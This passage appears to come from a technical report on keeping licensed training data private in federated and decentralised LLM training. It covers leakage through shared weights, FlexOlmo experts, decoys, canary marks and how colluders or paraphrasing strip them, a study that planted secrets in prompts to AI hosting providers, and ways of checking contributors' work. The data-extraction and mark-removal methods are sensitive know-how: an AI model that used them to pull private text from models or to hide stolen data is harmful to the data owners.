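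Federated training can also work when each site has a different kind of data. Kotevska and colleagues describe a second project in which four supercomputers fine-tuned a model on separate groups of chemistry tasks. Over eight exchanges, the model's loss on test data fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and the shared model did better than any site's own model.

Sharing weights still leaks some text. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, had four participants fine-tune a shared model on emails, using each email only once. One participant then tried to recover the others' emails from the shared model. Given the first 80 per cent of an email, a Llama model with 8 billion weights reproduced the rest almost exactly for 4 of the 1,000 emails tested in the first ten rounds and 15 of the 1,000 tested in the last ten. Some of these emails may have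 ended in standard text that is easy to guess.

A participant can improve the attack by comparing successive versions of the model and favouring words whose probability has just risen. This increased leakage from the 8-billion-weight model by 21 per cent when the participant used part of the text as a prompt. Guo and colleagues tested several defences, including differential privacy, and found that they reduced leakage but also made the model worse.

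#### FlexOlmo

Federated training requires repeated exchanges, and every participant receives the whole model. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, avoid the exchanges by having each owner train a separate part of a mixture of experts:

1. The coordinator trains a model with 7 billion weights on public text and gives every owner a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates the model's feed-forward blocks. It freezes the originals and the attention layers, and trains the duplicates on its own data. The duplicates become that owner's expert.
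3. The owner also trains a router vector, which measures how well a token suits its expert.
4. The coordinator puts all the experts and router vectors into one model. For each token, the router picks the experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs.

Every expert was trained to work with the same frozen model, so the experts work together without further training. An owner can withdraw later by having the coordinator delete its expert.

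Shi and colleagues simulated seven data owners with private datasets such as news, code and mathematics. The combined model scored an average of 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. This is a 24 per cent improvement, although the paper's abstract gives 41 per cent.

A smaller test shows how keeping the data apart can limit performance. With four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much. FlexOlmo also needs more compute to run, because the full version uses 20 billion weights for each token, compared with 7 billion for the public model.

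The experts can reveal some of their training text. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and let it try ten times to continue the text. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90 per cent similar to the original:

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which had not seen the mathematics set | 0.1% |
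| Ordinary model trained on the mathematics set | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Model deliberately overfitted to a small dataset | 60% |

The mathematics expert trained on its data three times, so Shi and colleagues consider these extraction rates an upper limit for their seven datasets. The attacker also needs the start of each document. Extraction is therefore a poor way to copy a dataset, but a single leaked medical record could still be serious.

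The router vector gives away the general subject of the data, because it starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents. *MetaMoE* (2026) proposes mixing in public documents. If an owner has N private documents and adds m public ones, the shared vector is

e = N/(N + m) · μ_private + m/(N + m) · μ_public

*MetaMoE* argues that an attacker can't recover the private average without knowing N, the number of private documents. But if N is much larger than m, the number of public documents, the mixture is already close to the private average. With a million private documents and 10,000 public ones, the mixture is 99 per cent private. In FlexOlmo, data owners fine-tune the vector before sharing it, so it is no longer exactly the private average.

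FlexOlmo protects data owners from the coordinator, but a developer who already owns all the data needs to protect it from contributors. Such a developer could train the public model on outside nodes and the private experts in-house. Each FlexOlmo expert trained on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the public model's one trillion. This split would let the developer keep sensitive text from contributors even when there is too much of it for an annealing phase.

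### Rewriting the text or adding decoys

A developer can also use a language model to rewrite licensed text and send contributors only the new version. The rewriting has to happen on trusted machines, since whoever runs the model sees the original.

A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads or writes, and training needs about six. If an 8-billion-weight model reads and rewrites text for a model of Covenant-72B's size, this adds

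(4 × 8 billion) / (6 × 70.6 billion) ≈ 8 per cent

to the arithmetic of training on that text. If licensed text makes up 5 per cent of the data, the cost is about 0.4 per cent of the whole run. The real cost would be higher, because GPUs are less efficient when they write one token at a time.

Rewriting the training text hides its exact wording, but contributors still receive the facts and arguments and can still estimate the data mixture. A close paraphrase can also infringe copyright, and a licence may forbid making one. Good synthetic text is itself valuable, so the developer may end up sending contributors text that a competitor can't get anywhere else instead of text that the competitor could license.

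Decoys are meant to hide the mixture. Suppose a share q of what contributors receive is decoy data. If p is a source's share of the real data and d is its share of the decoys, contributors see a share of

s = (1 − q)·p + q·d

For example, if code makes up 15 per cent of the real data, and a fifth of what contributors receive is decoy code, they see 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 = 32 per cent code. Even a contributor who knows that q is 20 per cent can only work out that

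(s − q)/(1 − q) ≤ p ≤ s/(1 − q)

which puts the real share of code between 15 and 40 per cent. The width of this range is q/(1 − q), or 25 percentage points. The extra compute spent on decoys is also q/(1 − q), or 25 per cent. Each percentage point of uncertainty therefore costs at least 1 per cent more compute.

Decoys hide the real data mixture only if the coordinator discards the training done on them. Otherwise the model trains on the decoys too, and the mixture that contributors see is the real one. Each Covenant-72B update combined 30 steps, so the coordinator couldn't have removed the effect of a few decoy batches. It would have had to give a peer only decoys for a whole round and then reject that peer's update. But every peer downloaded the updates that the validator selected, so a peer could have checked whether its own was used and ignored the data from rounds when it wasn't.

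Decoys protect the text even less, because a contributor still receives all the real documents in its shards. A quality filter can remove poor decoys, and any that are good enough to pass it are also useful training text.

### Limiting each node's share

A coordinator can limit the data each contributor's node collects by using download links that open only that node's shards and soon expire. It can also give a node the same shards on every pass over the data, so later passes reveal no new text. These limits add little overhead, but they don't work against someone who joins under several names, so the coordinator also needs to know who its contributors are.

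### Marking each copy

If no two nodes receive the same document, the coordinator can trace a leaked file without marks by looking up which node received the documents in it. Marks are useful when several nodes receive the same text, or when the only evidence is a competitor's model.

The usual mark for tracing a leak is a canary, an invented passage that exists nowhere else. The coordinator could add a sentence about a fictional chemist with a random ten-digit laboratory number, using a different name and number for each node. If the sentence turns up in a leaked file, the coordinator checks which node received that version. The chance that someone else's text contains the same number in the same place is about one in ten billion.

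#### Testing a competitor's model

Finding a canary in a model is harder. The coordinator can write 1,000 similar canaries, send one to a node and keep the other 999 secret, then check whether a competitor's model gives the sent canary the lowest loss. If the node is innocent, the chance of that happening is one in 1,000. If the coordinator repeats the test for 20 innocent nodes, the chance that at least one looks guilty is about 2 per cent.

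Many commercial models return only text, so the coordinator can't measure the loss. It would have to type the start of a canary and see whether the model completes it. If a model memorised canaries as rarely as Shi and colleagues' model memorised mathematics documents, each would have a 1.6 per cent chance of appearing. With 200 canaries in a node's data, the chance that at least one appears is

1 − (1 − 0.016)²⁰⁰ = 96 per cent

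That model trained on its data three times. A competitor's model would probably memorise fewer canaries if it trained on the stolen text only once, or if the competitor mixed that text with far more of its own.

#### Colluders and paraphrases

Two contributors with copies of the same document can compare them and delete any sentence that appears in only one. The coordinator could instead mark a document by choosing between two equally good words in several places. Seven such choices give 128 versions, enough for the 70 participants in Covenant-72B. But colluders can find these marks too. Suppose two contributors have versions with the following choices in four places:

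| Copy | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contributor | A | B | B | A |
| Second contributor | A | A | B | B |
| Mixed version | A | B | B | B |

The mixed version matches neither contributor and may match an innocent third contributor. Some codes are designed to identify at least one member of a colluding group, but the number of marks they need grows with the square of the group's size.

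A single contributor can remove word-choice marks by paraphrasing the text with a language model. The fictional chemist might remain in the text, because a faithful paraphrase keeps names and numbers. A contributor who suspects canaries could remove sentences with an unusually high loss, since random numbers are hard to predict, or claims that appear nowhere on the web. This would also remove some rare and useful text, so canaries at least make a stolen dataset worse or harder to clean.

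### What planted secrets found at AI hosting companies

In 2026 the security company Dragos used canaries to find out who reads customers' prompts to AI services. The tests involved prompts to finished models, not training data, but the hosting companies, like contributors, process someone else's text on their own machines.

Between July and November, a team at Dragos sent about two million prompts containing unique web links and credentials. The credentials included working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). Anyone who used a key or opened a link must have obtained it from the prompt. HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, published the results in November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026).

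#### Theft by outsiders

Attackers had broken into three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the fullest account. In the largest breach, the attacker copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the hosting company had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it arrived. The attacker tried some of the keys within hours.

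A canary in a leaked shard would identify the machine the shard came from, but not whether the owner sold the shard or a hacker stole it from an honest contributor.

#### Access by the companies handling the prompts

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, sellers offered cheap access to models and logged the prompts. One seller in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. Another service had been forwarding some of its customers' traffic to this marketplace without telling the customers.

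A Chinese AI lab that Dragos didn't name opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or for "Zero Data Retention", a setting meant to prevent storage. The lab's systems also opened links in prompts sent to American companies that resell its models.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosting companies, responded by dropping three of them. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each one model at one company), some only as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

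After OpenRouter's announcement, the Chinese developer MiniMax said publicly that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and opened some of them automatically (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). It said it had found no sign that prompts or responses had otherwise reached third parties. An opened link proves that software processed the prompt, but not that a person studied it or a developer trained on it.

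In another case, someone posted a link from a prompt in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so the person who posted it must have had access to the stored prompt.

The study shows that a promise not to keep data is weak protection, even from established companies. It can't show how many companies read prompts without using the links or keys. This limitation matters more for training data. A competitor who trains on a stolen shard has no reason to open a link or try a key, so these canaries wouldn't alert the developer.

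### Checking the work without revealing more

The coordinator also has to make sure that contributors do the training they are paid for, and whoever checks the work needs access to some of what the coordinator is trying to hide.

#### Code integrity

A code check like Node-0's reveals the least, because the checker needs a record of the approved program but no training text. It is also weak, since the correct program can still process the wrong data, and an owner who controls the machine may be able to fake the answer.

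Contributors may want to check the code too. Kotevska and colleagues describe a system in which reviewers inspect and sign a program, and each site decides which reviewers to trust. A coordinator could use this to reassure contributors without publishing the source code, although the program would still run on their machines.

#### Loss comparison

Gauntlet's validator compares how much a peer's update improves the model on assigned and on unassigned text. For a sample of text D, it calculates

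improvement = loss on D before the update − loss on D after it

For example, if the loss falls by 0.008 on the assigned text and by 0.005 on the other text, the peer probably trained on its own data. If the figures are reversed, the peer gets a negative score. The results are noisy, so the validator keeps a running ranking over many rounds.

The validator therefore needs the whole model, each peer's separate update, that peer's assigned text and a sample of other text. Outside validators would see the weights that the pipeline is meant to hide. The test also works only partly when owners keep their data, because nobody else has the assigned text. The coordinator could then test updates only on public text, which shows whether the updates help but not what the owner trained on.

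A coordinator has enough compute to run this test itself. If it tests 24 peers per round, each on ten assigned and ten unassigned sequences, before and after the update, it needs 960 forward passes, or about 2 million tokens. A forward pass takes about a third of the arithmetic of a training step, so the test uses about 6 per cent of the compute that one peer uses in a round.

#### Repeating the work

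The most direct check is to repeat a node's work and compare the results. The checker needs the same starting weights, optimiser state, data, code, settings and random seeds. Even then, different GPUs can round numbers differently, so the coordinator has to allow for small differences.

The coordinator needs to repeat only a small random sample. If it repeats 2 per cent of rounds, a node that fakes 100 rounds gets caught with a probability of

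1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87 per cent

For a run the size of Covenant-72B, this would take one eight-GPU machine about 27 days. If the coordinator gives this job to other contributors instead, as Psyche's designers plan to, marks become less useful for tracing leaks, because a canary from a repeated round could have leaked from either of two machines.

| Check | What the checker must have | What an outside checker would learn |
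|---|---|---|
| Code integrity | A record of the approved program | Nothing about the training text |
| Loss comparison | The whole model, each peer's update, its assigned text and some other text | All the weights and samples of every peer's data |
| Repeating a full replica's round | The model, optimiser state, exact data, code, settings and seeds | Everything the first node received for that round |
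| Repeating one pipeline stage's work | The stage's weights and optimiser state, its incoming activations and gradients, code, settings and seeds | Everything that stage received |
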